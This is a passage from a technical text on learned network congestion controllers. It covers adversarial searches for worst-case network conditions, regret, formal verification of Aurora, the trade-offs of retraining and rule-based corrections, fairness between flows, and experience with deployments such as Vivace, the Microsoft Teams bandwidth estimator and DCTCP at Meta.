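In the tests described so far, researchers chose the network conditions by hand or drew them at random from a range. Such tests can miss a failure that occurs only under a particular sequence of speeds, delays and losses, and averaging the results can hide a failure that does occur. A controller that uses 95 per cent of the link on 99 paths and 10 per cent on the hundredth averages 94.2 per cent. A controller that uses 94 per cent on all 100 paths has a slightly lower average but is much safer to deploy.

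Researchers have written programs that search for conditions in which a given controller performs poorly. The results depend heavily on the program's definition of poor performance.

### Regret

If the program looks for the lowest throughput, it will end up with a link that has no capacity. As Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues point out in *AdvNet* (2026), every controller does badly on such a link, so the result is of no interest. A better target is regret, the performance a controller gives up compared with the best reference controller under the same conditions. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, define it as

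$$R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e),$$

where $e$ is a sequence of network conditions, $\pi$ the controller under test, $\Pi$ the set of reference controllers, and $J$ the expected total reward.

Suppose a learned controller, Cubic and BBR each run on three links, and the score is the percentage of the link in use.

| Link | Learned controller | Cubic | BBR | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
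| Steady | 95 | 96 | 94 | 1 |
| Frequent outages | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Fast, with bursts of loss | 30 | 35 | 90 | 60 |

A search for the lowest score finds the link with outages, although no algorithm could have done much better there. Searching for the highest regret instead leads to the third link, where BBR's result shows that 90 per cent was possible.

Regret also depends on the choice of references. The regret on the third link would be just 5 if Cubic were the only reference, because Cubic has the same weakness. If the reference were the link's full capacity, every controller would have some regret on a changing link, since no sender can know immediately that the link has sped up.

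### Searches against rule-based controllers

In 2019, Gilad and colleagues used reinforcement learning to generate conditions in which congestion controllers and video-streaming software fell far short of a modelled optimum. *CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) used a genetic algorithm instead. The program starts with 500 random traces, runs the controller on each and scores how badly it does. It keeps the traces on which the controller did worst and alters or combines them to make the next generation.

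Ray and Seshan applied this kind of search to simulated versions of BBR, Cubic and Reno. When they varied the link, they kept its average speed at 12 Mbps so that the search could not succeed just by removing capacity. The search still found traces on which BBR stalled permanently. Unnecessary retransmissions disrupted BBR's timing and produced delivery-rate measurements that were much too low. After ten such measurements, the last correct one expired, and BBR sent so slowly that its new measurements were low as well. Ray and Seshan also proposed favouring traces on which at least a few controllers do well, which is close to searching for regret.

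Ahmed and colleagues moved the search from simulation to the real Linux code, running in emulation. Their program, AdvNet, varies the link speed between 1 and 100 Mbps and the latency between 5 and 100 ms, in steps lasting 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, to maximise the gap between the target and a chosen reference. Emulation adds noise, so the highest score among hundreds of traces is partly due to chance. AdvNet therefore uses the last tenth of its running time to retest the best 25 traces, repeatedly discarding the lower-scoring half.

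One search compared the 17 controllers in the Linux kernel with one another, once on throughput alone and once on throughput and delay together. It found adverse conditions in 448 of the 544 comparisons, and every controller had at least one substantial weakness. In a separate test against the link's full capacity, the worst trace reduced throughput by 46 per cent for Cubic, 79 per cent for BBR and 85 per cent for Vegas.

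Some of BBR's losses came from a bug elsewhere in Linux, which appeared when a sudden drop in latency made packets arrive out of order. In another case, BBR shared a link with Cubic normally for 40 to 80 seconds, then sent one packet at a time for the rest of the test, so a 30-second test would not have revealed the problem.

All these controllers follow hand-written rules, and some have been in use for decades. High worst-case regret alone therefore does not show that a controller failed because it was learned.

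### Proofs about Aurora

A search can find failures but can't show that none remain, whereas formal verification can rule out violations of a precisely stated property. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduced whiRL, a tool for verifying neural-network policies, including Aurora. The user states a condition on the inputs and an output that should never occur under that condition. The solver either finds an input that meets the condition and produces the forbidden output or proves that none exists, even if infinitely many inputs meet the condition.

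Amir, Schapira and Katz's *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents the second version of the tool whiRL. One property it checks is that Aurora should not slow down when the network looks excellent, meaning that latency is almost constant and close to its minimum and packets arrive as fast as the sender sends them. The first version of whiRL had found that Aurora violates this property. For some histories of this kind, Aurora's output is negative, so it lowers its rate although nothing in its measurements suggests congestion.

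It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the solver may start from any history, including one that no real network would produce. Amir and colleagues showed how to calculate a limit on the size of the mistaken decrease, which would help distinguish a harmless decrease from a serious one.

They also proved two weaker properties: Aurora always eventually raises its rate if excellent conditions persist, and always eventually lowers its rate if poor conditions persist. The first version could follow only a limited number of steps, so it could not prove these properties for runs of unlimited length. Amir and colleagues did so by searching for a short sequence of decisions in which Aurora never raises its rate despite excellent conditions, or never lowers it despite poor ones. If no such sequence of length $k$ exists, a longer one cannot exist, because it would contain a sequence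 of length $k$.

For excellent conditions, $k=2$ was enough, so at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate. The solver took a few seconds. Poor conditions required $k=5$, and the solver took about four and a half hours, although the neural network had only 48 hidden units. Each extra decision adds another copy of the neural network to the problem, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the total number of units.

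The first proof doesn't rule out a steady fall in Aurora's sending rate. Aurora's largest decrease divides the rate by 1.025. If Aurora alternated between that decrease and an increase of 0.025 per cent, it would satisfy the property, but its rate would halve after about 28 pairs of decisions. Aurora's tests give no sign of this behaviour.

A live network can also fail to meet the proof's conditions. After a large rise in the base RTT, for example, Aurora's latency ratio stays too high to count as excellent, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The proof covers how the neural network responds to its inputs, but not whether those inputs describe the path correctly. It also leaves out the sending software, the timing of real packets and the other flows. Ray and Seshan similarly argue that formal models of rule-based controllers can hide bugs in the actual code.

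Verification revealed differences between copies of Aurora that ordinary scores could not. Amir and colleagues trained several copies to about the same average reward and examined when each failed to slow down despite heavy loss. For some copies, this depended on the absolute size of the sending ratios, and for others on the gap between the highest and lowest ratios. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) notes that Aurora's training involved mostly low congestion. The copies could therefore behave almost identically in training and still respond differently to severe congestion.

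### CCLab

These checks came after training and gave only a yes or no. *Canopy* (2024) describes a controller with formal verification built into its training. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested two learned controllers, Canopy and Orca, in *CCLab*. Their adversary is itself a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which observes the running controller and chooses the next disturbance.

In the first experiment, the adversary altered the minimum RTT that the controller received. Chen and colleagues initially rewarded the adversary for any harm to throughput or delay, but the results were hard to compare because Orca and Canopy ended up with longer queues, while BBR and Vegas used less of the link but had shorter queues. The latter might be a different compromise between throughput and delay rather than worse control. They then had the adversary reduce link use while keeping queueing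 delay about as high as normal or higher.

Errors of up to 5 per cent in the minimum RTT made little difference, except to BBR, whose link use fell from 81 to 77 per cent. With errors of up to 50 per cent, link use fell by about 3 percentage points for Canopy, 8 for Orca, 11 for Vegas and 15 for BBR. Canopy's long queue may have helped. Its normal queueing delay was 19 ms, compared with 3 to 6 ms for the others, and a sender with packets waiting at the bottleneck can reduce its window somewhat before the link goes idle.

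This result need not contradict the evidence that an out-of-date minimum RTT severely impairs learned controllers, because the errors in that case are much larger. When the base RTT jumps from 20 to 200 ms, as in the earlier example, the recorded minimum is 90 per cent too low and stays wrong for the rest of the flow.

In the second experiment, the adversary changed the link speed, between 1 and 96 Mbps, instead of the measurements. With no other limits, it switched between the two extremes. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the average change per step at 48 Mbps, which still allows very abrupt changes. They compared each controller's worst result with its average on random traces within the same limits.

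| Controller | Link use on random traces (%) | Lowest link use on adversarial traces (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 |
| Orca | 95.6 | 83.5 | 12.1 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 80.3 | 18.4 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 75.7 | 18.8 |
| LP | 85.6 | 56.0 | 29.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are generally more robust than rule-based ones, and they attribute this to faster reactions. Orca and Canopy changed their windows much more drastically than the other controllers, and in an example trace Orca's window closely followed the available capacity. LP had the largest drop, but part of it is intentional because LP is meant for background transfers and gives way at the first sign of congestion.

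However, each drop compares a controller with its own results on easier traces, and the worst trace differs between controllers, so these drops do not measure regret.

| Trace designed against | Orca | Cubic | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 83.5%, 22 ms | 81.0%, 20 ms | 83.6%, 21 ms |
| Orca | 85.5%, 62 ms | 95.4%, 51 ms | 95.8%, 55 ms |

The tests measured link use and queueing delay. Orca's link use was lowest on the trace designed against Illinois, but the two rule-based controllers, Cubic and Illinois, did no better there, so Orca's regret in link use was close to zero. On the trace designed against Orca, it used slightly more of the link, but Cubic and Illinois used 10 points more than Orca and also had shorter queues. This second trace shows the real failure, even though Orca's link use dropped less on it. Orca did much better than Cubic on some other traces, so ranking the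 controllers by regret would require a new search for each one.

The experiment also kept the link delay at 10 ms. Chen and colleagues expect changes in delay to matter less than changes in speed, but they didn't test this, and learned controllers in the Sussex experiments did worst when the base RTT rose. CCLab's results support the narrower conclusion that Orca and Canopy cope fairly well with fast changes in link speed when there is one flow and the link delay is fixed.

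### ReGuard's search

Hè and colleagues used a system called ReGuard to search directly for regret. They applied it to Sage and to two learned controllers for other tasks: Pensieve, which chooses video quality, and Park, which distributes jobs among servers.

The search for Sage's worst case uses a reinforcement-learning program that sets the link's speed and, in some configurations, its delay and loss for each interval. Sage, BBR, Cubic and NewReno (a version of Reno) all run under those conditions, and the best of the three rule-based controllers becomes the reference. The program's reward is how much the reference outperforms Sage. Each controller has its own emulated link, so none affects another's queue, and all four links change at the same time.

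AdvNet, like ReGuard, searches for conditions that maximise the gap between a controller's performance and a reference's, so Hè and colleagues are inaccurate when they describe it as a search for low reward that often ends in outages. They describe Gilad's 2019 method the same way, but according to Ahmed and colleagues it compared controllers with an optimum. ReGuard differs in using the best of several references for each set of conditions. A search with a single reference can miss large weaknesses. When Ahmed and colleagues scored BBR on throughput and delay together, only 6 of the 16 possible references revealed one.

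ReGuard also comes with a bound on what the search misses. Let $e^*$ be the true worst case and $\tilde e$ the conditions that the search returns. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which the search falls short of the highest gap it could have found, and $\delta$ the most by which the reference it used falls short of the best possible reference at $e^*$. Then

$$R(\tilde e) \ge R(e^*) - \varepsilon - \delta.$$

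The proof takes three steps. First, the regret at $\tilde e$ is at least the gap the search measured there, because a better reference could only widen that gap. Second, the measured gap is within $\varepsilon$ of the gap at $e^*$. Third, the gap at $e^*$ is within $\delta$ of the true regret there. If the search found a regret of 0.60 and both errors were 0.05, the true worst-case regret would be at most 0.70.

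But Hè and colleagues haven't measured $\varepsilon$, and they acknowledge that a reinforcement-learning search isn't guaranteed to come close to the optimum. $\delta$ depends on which controllers count as possible references. If only BBR, Cubic and NewReno count, $\delta$ is zero, but then the bound doesn't cover what a better controller could achieve. Sage's worst case is at least as bad as its performance in the conditions the search found, but the theorem can't show how much worse it might be until someone measures both errors.

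### What the search found in Sage

Sage's average gap was 63.8 per cent on the conditions that ReGuard found and 1.7 per cent on normal traces, which came from internet paths and mobile networks. These percentages refer to a combined score and not to throughput alone. In each interval, the score is

$$0.60\,\frac{\text{delivery rate}}{\text{capacity}} + 0.25\,\frac{\text{base RTT}}{\text{current RTT}} - 0.15 \times \text{loss},$$

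with loss measured relative to capacity. A full link with no queue and no loss scores 0.85. A sender that transmits almost nothing still scores about 0.25 for its empty queue, which is 71 per cent below the maximum. If the reference scores 0.85 and Sage has neither queue nor loss, a gap of 63.8 per cent means that Sage is using only about 10 per cent of the link. The highest gap in the search, 70.2 per cent, would mean that it is nearly idle.

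Random sampling did surprisingly well. It produced a gap of 40.7 per cent, at which Sage would be using about 42 per cent of the link, on the same assumptions as before. ReGuard's gap was 1.6 times as large. For Park and Pensieve, though, ReGuard's gap was six to seven times that of the strongest alternative.

Sage's weakness therefore covers a large part of the conditions that the search could choose from, and a tester with no special tools could have discovered most of it. This agrees with Sage's poor result on the randomly changing path in the Sussex tests. The 40 per cent loss may not apply to ordinary paths, because random sampling draws evenly from the full range of each setting and so produces strange combinations far more often than the internet does.

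In the most striking case, a fast link with intermittent loss, Sage got 94 per cent less throughput than BBR. Sage had coped reasonably well with random loss in the Sussex tests. Timing may be one reason for the difference, since ReGuard can place losses in short bursts when they do the most damage, whereas random losses are spread out.

In another trace, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 when the link dropped from 150 to 5 Mbps, and the window took more than nine seconds to recover to half its earlier size. BBR's window was back above 1,300 packets within 100 ms. Hè and colleagues consider BBR's faster recovery better, but 1,300 packets take about three seconds to cross a 5 Mbps link, so they would have formed a very long queue unless BBR's pacing kept most of them from being sent.

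Sage was right to slow down when capacity dropped, so comparing it with BBR is fairer after capacity returns. After the longest slow period, BBR's window passed 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds of the link returning to 150 Mbps, while Sage's took 1.85 seconds to pass 100 packets.

Hè and colleagues didn't run the same search against BBR or Cubic with Sage among the references. AdvNet's results suggest that such a search would also find large gaps. The 63.8 per cent figure is good evidence that Sage has a serious avoidable weakness, but it can't show that Sage has a worse worst case than the controllers it would replace.

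### Rules that correct Sage

ReGuard also uses the runs it finds to correct the controller. For each decision in a run with high regret, it compares Sage's action with that of the reference that did better, and labels the state "back off", "push harder" or "abstain". A rule-learning program then looks for simple conditions that predict the label. Each condition compares one of Sage's 69 inputs with a percentile of that input's values on normal traces.

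One of the resulting rules applies when recent loss is in its top 5 per cent, the RTT is in its lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in its lowest tenth. Despite the heavy loss, the short RTT suggests that there is no queue, so the rule makes Sage send more aggressively by adding a small fixed amount to its action, within the usual limits. If no rule matches, Sage's action is unchanged. Sage stays in control throughout, whereas other guards switch to a different controller. The rules leave Sage's weights unchanged and raise its decision time from about 41 per cent of the 10 ms available to at most 50 per cent.

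The first set of rules closed 80 per cent of Sage's gap on the conditions ReGuard had found. It also closed at least 90 per cent of the gap on traces from two other methods, which were not used to learn the rules, and a third of the small gap on normal traces.

A harder test is to search again with the rules in place, because the new search can target whatever the rules missed. This search found an average gap of 15.3 per cent. Hè and colleagues added the new failures to their data, relearned the rules and repeated the process. The gap fell to 3.8 per cent after the second round and stayed there after the third. All these figures come from the same kind of search, so a weakness that it tends to miss would remain after every round.

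### Why retraining did worse

The usual remedy for such failures is to retrain the neural network on them. Hè and colleagues tried this with Sage, using methods that included Genet, which generates progressively harder network conditions. Sage recovered only part of the lost throughput in the lossy case and did worse on normal traces. In the worst instance, its gap on normal traces grew about fifteenfold, which would take it from 1.7 to roughly 25 per cent. They attribute this to the neural network's shared weights, because a change that makes Sage send more aggressively under loss also changes its behaviour in other conditions.

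The comparison with direct retraining was not quite even, though. Sage learns from recordings, and Hè and colleagues retrained it on recordings of itself on the difficult traces. These contain many examples of Sage failing but none of BBR succeeding under the same conditions, whereas the rules came from comparing Sage's failures with BBR's successes. Direct retraining also used only traces from the searches and random sampling, with no normal traces.

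CCLab's results suggest that the mixture matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues continued Orca's training with different proportions of adversarial traces.

| Adversarial share of training traces | Link use on random traces (%) | Link use on the adversarial trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 95.6 | 85.5 |
| 10% | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| 20% | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| 50% | 69.6 | 88.7 |
| 80% | 33.7 | 90.4 |
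| 100% | 34.2 | 57.2 |

Retraining Orca on adversarial traces alone cut its link use on random traces to about a third, much like Sage's loss of normal performance. When adversarial traces made up 20 per cent of the training data, Orca improved by 6 points on the adversarial trace and lost about 5 on the random ones, or only 1 according to another table in the same paper. Some retraining can therefore help without ruining normal performance, but the results are erratic. A 10 per cent share made Orca worse on both kinds of trace, so a developer could not assume that a small share was safe.

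### Fairness between flows

ReGuard's score has no term for fairness, and its search runs one flow on each emulated link. This is especially concerning for rules that make Sage send more aggressively. One such rule applies when recent loss is low and both the highest and the average recent delivery rates are in the lowest tenth of their normal range. On an otherwise empty link, that pattern suggests that Sage has failed to speed up again after a drop.

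But a flow that shares its link fairly can produce the same measurements. If 20 flows share a 100 Mbps link with a deep buffer, each should get 5 Mbps and may lose few packets. If 5 Mbps falls in the lowest tenth of Sage's normal rates, the rule applies, and Sage sends faster than its fair share. When all 20 flows run the corrected Sage, they all send faster and the queue grows.

The same rule might make sharing fairer when Sage competes with Cubic in a deep buffer, where Sage tends to yield bandwidth. In a shallow buffer, where Sage can already crowd Cubic out, the extra pressure could worsen the imbalance. Hè and colleagues left fairness between flows to future work, so they did not measure these effects.

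## Live networks and what an operator would notice

The failures described so far happened in simulated or emulated networks, where researchers knew each link's capacity and could run other controllers under the same conditions. Companies that send live traffic usually can't do either. Some have used learned software to control live traffic anyway, and their published results are mostly good.

### Vivace in commercial services

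The longest record of live use is for Vivace, which tries different rates while it sends and has no trained policy. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues, 2025) describes six years of running a modified version for video streaming, game downloads and other services. Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues work for Compira Labs, the company behind the system.

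Their first version behaved erratically on real networks. Academic tests of Vivace had mostly used flows with plenty of data to send, large bandwidth-delay products and conditions that changed little. Short videos on mobile networks, by contrast, arrive in bursts with long silences between them.

| Problem on live networks | Change to Vivace |
|---|---|
| Each change of rate took two to four trials of about two RTTs each | Every change of rate also counts as a trial, which makes decisions three to five times faster |
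| Small steps were too slow when a path suddenly got worse | "Emergency brakes" cut the rate sharply if loss exceeds about 10%, latency is excessive or throughput falls far below the sending rate |
| Some trials contained too few packets to measure | Trials last longer on paths with a small BDP, and the sender ignores those in which the application sent too little |
| Noise distorted the measurements | The sender discards outliers and ignores brief losses |

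On a path with a 100 ms RTT, the original version needed 0.4 to 0.8 seconds for each rate change. The emergency brakes respond only when a flow sends too much. If a flow sends too little, Vivace still has to detect the spare capacity through its ordinary trials.

A separate program in the cloud does learn from past traffic. Every 10 to 20 minutes, it adjusts a few of Vivace's parameters, such as the penalty for loss, for each service and group of destinations. These settings can go out of date, much as a trained policy can. Cohen and colleagues warn that settings learned before an outage or a route change may perform poorly afterwards. The system therefore returns to a safe configuration if results stay below average or if loss and latency are unusually high.

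In month-long trials in two Latin American countries, viewers spent 24 and 29 per cent less of their viewing time waiting for video to load than with Cubic. In North America, the median download time for PlayStation games fell by more than half compared with BBR. Each of these trials had only one server per controller at a site, so differences between servers may have contributed to the gains. The results are good evidence that online probing can work on live networks, but little evidence of how a policy that stays fixed after training would perform.

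### Pre-trained controllers

Pre-trained policies have a much shorter history on live networks. When Meta AI (2019) announced its training framework, *MVFST-RL*, it knew of no reinforcement-learning congestion controller in production and hoped to test its own there. The framework keeps packets flowing while the policy computes its next action, which makes it more realistic than earlier training software that paused the sender. Meta doesn't appear to have published any production results. The owner of the framework's code repository archived it on 31 October 2023, but that doesn't show that a trial failed or even took place.

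Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) report in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* that there was still no learned controller in production, which they attribute partly to computing time. A data-centre controller has to decide within one or two microseconds, but their neural network took 450. They converted it into decision trees, which took 0.9 microseconds, and ran these on the network cards of a live cluster of 64 computers. The controller did better than two rule-based ones, DCQCN and Swift, but the traffic came from standard benchmarks, so no customer depended on it.

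The clearest example of a pre-trained neural network controlling customers' traffic is in Microsoft Teams. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network at the receiving end of a call that estimates the available bandwidth every 60 ms. The sender uses the estimate to set its audio and video bitrates. This is a narrower task than Orca's or Sage's, because a video call rarely needs more than a few megabits per second.

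Khairy and colleagues trained the neural network offline on records of about a million real calls, all of which had used an older rule-based estimator. Because the calls were real, the training conditions were probably much closer to those after release than an emulator's would have been. The reward was call quality as predicted by models fitted to people's ratings.

The rollout began in shadow mode, in which new software computes its outputs on live traffic while the old software stays in control. This can reveal crashes and absurd estimates, but not whether the new estimates are better. If the old estimator outputs 2 Mbps and the new one outputs 3 Mbps, only a call that sends at 3 Mbps can show whether the network has room for it. After shadow mode, Khairy and colleagues gave the new estimator to gradually larger groups of users, ending with a two-week randomised trial of more than 25 million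 calls.

Among calls that users rated, the share rated poor fell from 1.80 to 1.60 per cent. An automatic video-quality score rose only from 4.170 to 4.172, and audio quality barely changed. In laboratory tests on 30 emulated networks, the new estimator's average score was never more than 0.008 points below the old one's. Khairy and colleagues conclude that the improvements don't come with occasional severe failures.

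But 30 fixed networks can't establish that, and an average over millions of calls can hide rare failures. If one call in a thousand had lost a full point of video quality, 25,000 calls would have been noticeably worse, but the average would have fallen by only 0.001 points, less than the overall gain.

Other companies use learning to adjust or select hand-written rules. In its calling apps, Meta (2024) uses neural networks to classify packet loss as random or not and to predict congestion a few seconds ahead, and a rule-based estimator changes its settings in response. *Learning Production-Optimized Congestion Control Selection for Alibaba Cloud CDN* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues) describes AliCCS, which learns to choose among established controllers and ran for over a year on servers that deliver web content. Mortise, listed in USENIX's *NSDI '26 Spring Accepted Papers*, adjusts the parameters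 of rule-based controllers in real time, and its designers report better downloads and video streaming in production. In all these designs, a hand-written rule still sets the rate, though a mistake by the learned part can lead to the wrong rule or bad settings.

There appears to be no public report of a pre-trained congestion controller failing in production. This is only weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because few companies have described deploying one, and a company may quietly drop a controller that does badly in a trial. The lack of reports is better evidence against failures that users would notice. If the Teams estimator regularly broke calls, some of its millions of daily users would probably have complained. But if a controller only makes downloads slower than they could be, users and engineers may never notice.

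### A flow that stays too slow

Suppose a learned controller sends over a 40 Mbps link with a base RTT of 40 ms. It keeps 133 packets in flight, which fills the link without a queue. The link then speeds up to 100 Mbps, but the controller keeps sending at 40 Mbps, much as Orca failed to use new capacity in one of the Sussex tests.

The sender gets no notice of the change. Acknowledgements keep arriving at the same pace, because that pace now depends on how fast the sender transmits. The RTT stays at 40 ms and there is no loss. The policy therefore receives the same inputs as before and keeps holding the rate. A window of 133 packets is valid, so the software reports no error and the connection stays open.

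The flow's history also makes the low rate look correct. The sender has never exceeded 40 Mbps, so a policy that divides current throughput by the highest recorded throughput gets a ratio of 1. Computing the training reward during the flow wouldn't expose the problem either. Under Aurora's formula, the flow earns about 33,300 points whether it fills a 40 Mbps link or leaves most of a 100 Mbps link idle. That reward is low only compared with the 83,300 points possible on the faster link, and the sender doesn't have that figure.

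Meta's engineers can check a classifier's prediction of congestion once the next four seconds have passed, but when a classifier labels a loss as random, they have no true answer to compare the label with.

An operator has more information than the sender, but much of it looks the same when the link really is slow.

| Source of information | Link now runs at 100 Mbps | Link still runs at 40 Mbps |
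|---|---|---|
| Sender's log | 40 Mbps, 40 ms RTT, no loss | The same |
| Dashboard for the service | Steady throughput, few retransmissions, no errors | The same |
| Dashboard for the link, if the operator has one | 40% in use | 100% in use |
| Side-by-side trial | Another controller reaches perhaps 95 Mbps | Another controller reaches at most 40 Mbps |

A video service usually has no dashboard for the link, because the link belongs to the customer's internet provider. The provider can measure how much of the link is in use, but 40 per cent utilisation could just mean that demand is low. The sender's log can rule this out if it records when the application had nothing to send, as Cohen and colleagues do, but it still can't show whether the link is slow or the controller is sending too slowly.

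The trial shows the loss directly, since a 1 GB file takes 200 seconds at 40 Mbps and 84 seconds at 95 Mbps. The operator has to run the two controllers at different times or on separate, similar links. If they share a link, the other controller can use only the 60 Mbps that the first leaves free, and the loss looks much smaller. In a test in a moving car, Cohen and colleagues switched controllers every 30 seconds.

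Even in a large trial, an operator can miss a problem that affects only a few flows, because the average barely changes. To find those flows, the operator would have to break the results down by path type, which requires some idea of where the controller might fail.

Cubic, BBR and Vivace are less prone to this failure because they keep testing for capacity. A trained policy can also learn to do this, but it may stop testing in conditions it was not trained on.

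### When the cost falls on another flow

An unfair controller can be even harder to notice because its operator's own measurements improve. Suppose a new controller shares a 100 Mbps link with another company's Cubic flow and takes 90 Mbps. Its operator sees faster downloads. The slowdown appears only in the other company's records, where 10 Mbps looks like the result of a slow link or heavy evening traffic. The shares may also be steady, as they were when Astraea flows settled at unequal rates, so there may be no swings in throughput to alert either company.

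A side-by-side trial can make an unfair controller look better than it is. Suppose two customers of the same company share a 100 Mbps link. One customer's flow uses the new controller and gets 80 Mbps, and the other's uses the old controller and gets 20 Mbps. In the trial, the new controller looks four times as fast. But if the company switches everyone to it, each flow gets at most 50 Mbps, which is what each might have gotten if both had used the old controller.

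The size of this bias depends on how often the two groups share a bottleneck, which neither Cohen and colleagues nor Khairy and colleagues report. Cohen and colleagues do set a minimum for Vivace's loss penalty, partly to protect other traffic. They chose the permitted settings through controlled experiments, where they could also measure the competing flows.

### Production failures of rule-based controllers

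Rule-based controllers also fail in production, sometimes just as quietly. *A large-scale deployment of DCTCP* (Dhamija, Madhavan et al., 2024) describes how Meta replaced Cubic with DCTCP for traffic within its data-centre regions. Under DCTCP, switches mark packets when a queue passes a threshold, and the sender cuts its window in proportion to the share of marked packets, by half if all are marked and by a quarter if half are. Meta's engineers had problems with nearly every part of the network, although the design was eight years old when they began the project in 2018 and they had expected a smooth transition.

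In the first region to switch, many new connections began to time out, including those from a database client. The usual signals looked good, with less packet loss, fewer retransmissions and higher utilisation. But Meta also counted failed connection attempts, and that number rose sharply. The engineers then examined individual retransmissions and found that packets used to open connections were being lost.

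A packet capture showed that the server's replies to connection requests lacked the bits that identify DCTCP traffic, so switches applied Cubic's lower drop threshold to them. When DCTCP packets filled the buffer beyond that threshold, the switches dropped the replies. Giving each host its own queue solved the problem. Dhamija and colleagues consider themselves lucky that the database client waited long enough to retransmit, because many other services time out sooner and leave no retransmissions to investigate.

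In a small test, one DCTCP flow got 91 per cent of the link and another got 2 per cent, although similar shares of their packets carried congestion marks. The cause was a type of network card that usually held packets back until it had ten to deliver or 1 ms had passed. That delay hardly matters on the internet, but it is much longer than a typical RTT inside a data centre. With eight packets in flight, a flow runs at 960 Mbps if the RTT is 0.1 ms, but at 87 Mbps if the card adds 1 ms. Flows with large windows avoided the delay, so the shares stayed unequal.

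Meta checked that DCTCP was helping overall by comparing regions that had switched to it with regions that hadn't. It also turned DCTCP off in one region for a few hours, which cut throughput by about 10 per cent and increased retransmissions 4.5-fold. An operator could test a learned controller the same way.

*Disentangling Flaws in Linux DCTCP* (Misund and Briscoe, 2022) describes further performance problems, in Linux's DCTCP code, that kept appearing without an obvious pattern. One bug left capacity unused, and fixing it exposed another problem that put flows that started later at a disadvantage. Before Meta adopted machine learning for calls, it also had trouble telling whether its hand-tuned settings still suited the networks they were meant for.

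Operators sometimes abandon rule-based controllers altogether. Gangidi, Miao and colleagues (2024) report in *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* that Meta tried DCQCN on its AI training networks, then moved congestion management into the software that coordinates data exchange between processors. Peng, Wei and colleagues point out in *Barre* that DCQCN is still the usual choice in AI data centres.

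### Finding the cause

Failures of rule-based controllers are probably easier to explain, though not always easier to notice. In the test with shares of 91 and 2 per cent, the engineers knew that two DCTCP flows with similar marks should converge. Since they didn't, something outside the rule was probably interfering. The network card was delivering packets late, and it would have done the same to a learned controller. With Astraea or Sage, however, the unequal shares could equally come from the policy, so engineers would have to investigate the neural network as well as the operating system, network cards and switches.

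Rule-based controllers are probably easier to repair, too. Cohen and colleagues chose Vivace partly because each parameter has a clear meaning, and they warn that deep reinforcement learning could make decisions harder to understand and debug. If Vivace reacts too strongly to loss, an engineer can lower one parameter. A neural network usually has no single weight that controls this reaction, and retraining can change its behaviour in other conditions, as it did when Sage got worse on normal traces.

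Still, a readable rule doesn't make diagnosis easy. Dhamija and colleagues had to build new monitoring tools, and some of the hardware followed rules that its makers hadn't published. Weyulu (2025) found fundamental design problems in BBRv3, even though its rules are public. The paper, *Towards a Robust and Reproducible Evaluation Framework for Congestion Control Algorithms*, also argues that laboratory tests can't guarantee that any controller will perform well on real paths. Some learned controllers may be easier to inspect than others. Fuhrer and colleagues, for example, could analyse how their decision trees responded to past and current conditions.

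No company appears to have published a comparable account of tracing a production fault in a learned controller, so there is no direct evidence of how much harder it would be. An operator can return to an older controller without knowing the cause of a failure, although this may take time. At Meta, some connections lasted for days and couldn't switch from Cubic to DCTCP midway, because the two ends agree at the start whether to use marks. But a person or an automatic detector first has to notice that the new controller is doing badly.

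## Training on progressively harder networks

Operators would have fewer failures to detect if training prepared the policy for more kinds of network. Xia and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary training works poorly when it covers a wide range of networks. Their alternative, Genet, keeps the wide range but changes how often each kind of network appears during training.

### Two problems with ordinary training

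In ordinary training, the software draws networks at random from the whole range. Xia and colleagues trained Aurora this way on simulated networks from three ranges. The table gives the widest range and examples of the two narrower ones.

| Setting | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum link speed (Mbps) | 0.5–7 | 0.4–14 | 0.1–100 |
| Base RTT (ms) | 205–250 | 156–288 | 10–400 |
| Random loss (%) | 1–1.4 | 0.7–2 | 0–5 |
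| Buffer (packets) | 2–6 | 2–11 | 2–200 |

Each policy was tested on new networks from the range it was trained on, so none of the test conditions were unfamiliar. The policies' lead over BBR still shrank quickly as the range widened. They outperformed BBR on average but did worse on a substantial fraction of the networks.

Xia and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation. Training updates the policy after each batch of 20 to 50 networks, and batches drawn from a wide range of networks can differ a lot. One batch may contain many links with random loss, where the policy should keep sending when packets go missing. The next may contain many links with tiny buffers, where missing packets mean it should slow down. The updates then conflict, so training converges slowly.

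The other problem was that policies did poorly on networks from a different source than the ones they were trained on. Xia and colleagues trained a policy on Aurora's original range and compared it with BBR on new networks from that range. They then tested both on recordings of how the speed of real cellular and Ethernet connections changed over time, and BBR did much better on both sets. Training on recordings didn't solve the problem, because a policy trained on either set did worse than BBR on the other.

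These tests scored performance with a reward like Aurora's, which BBR was not designed to maximise, so the comparison if anything favoured the learned policies. But the training sets were small. The Ethernet set had 64 recordings of 30 seconds each, about half an hour in total, and policies trained on a larger and more varied set might have generalised better. Aurora's designers had reported good results far outside the same training range, but mostly on links with a steady speed.

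### Which networks are worth adding

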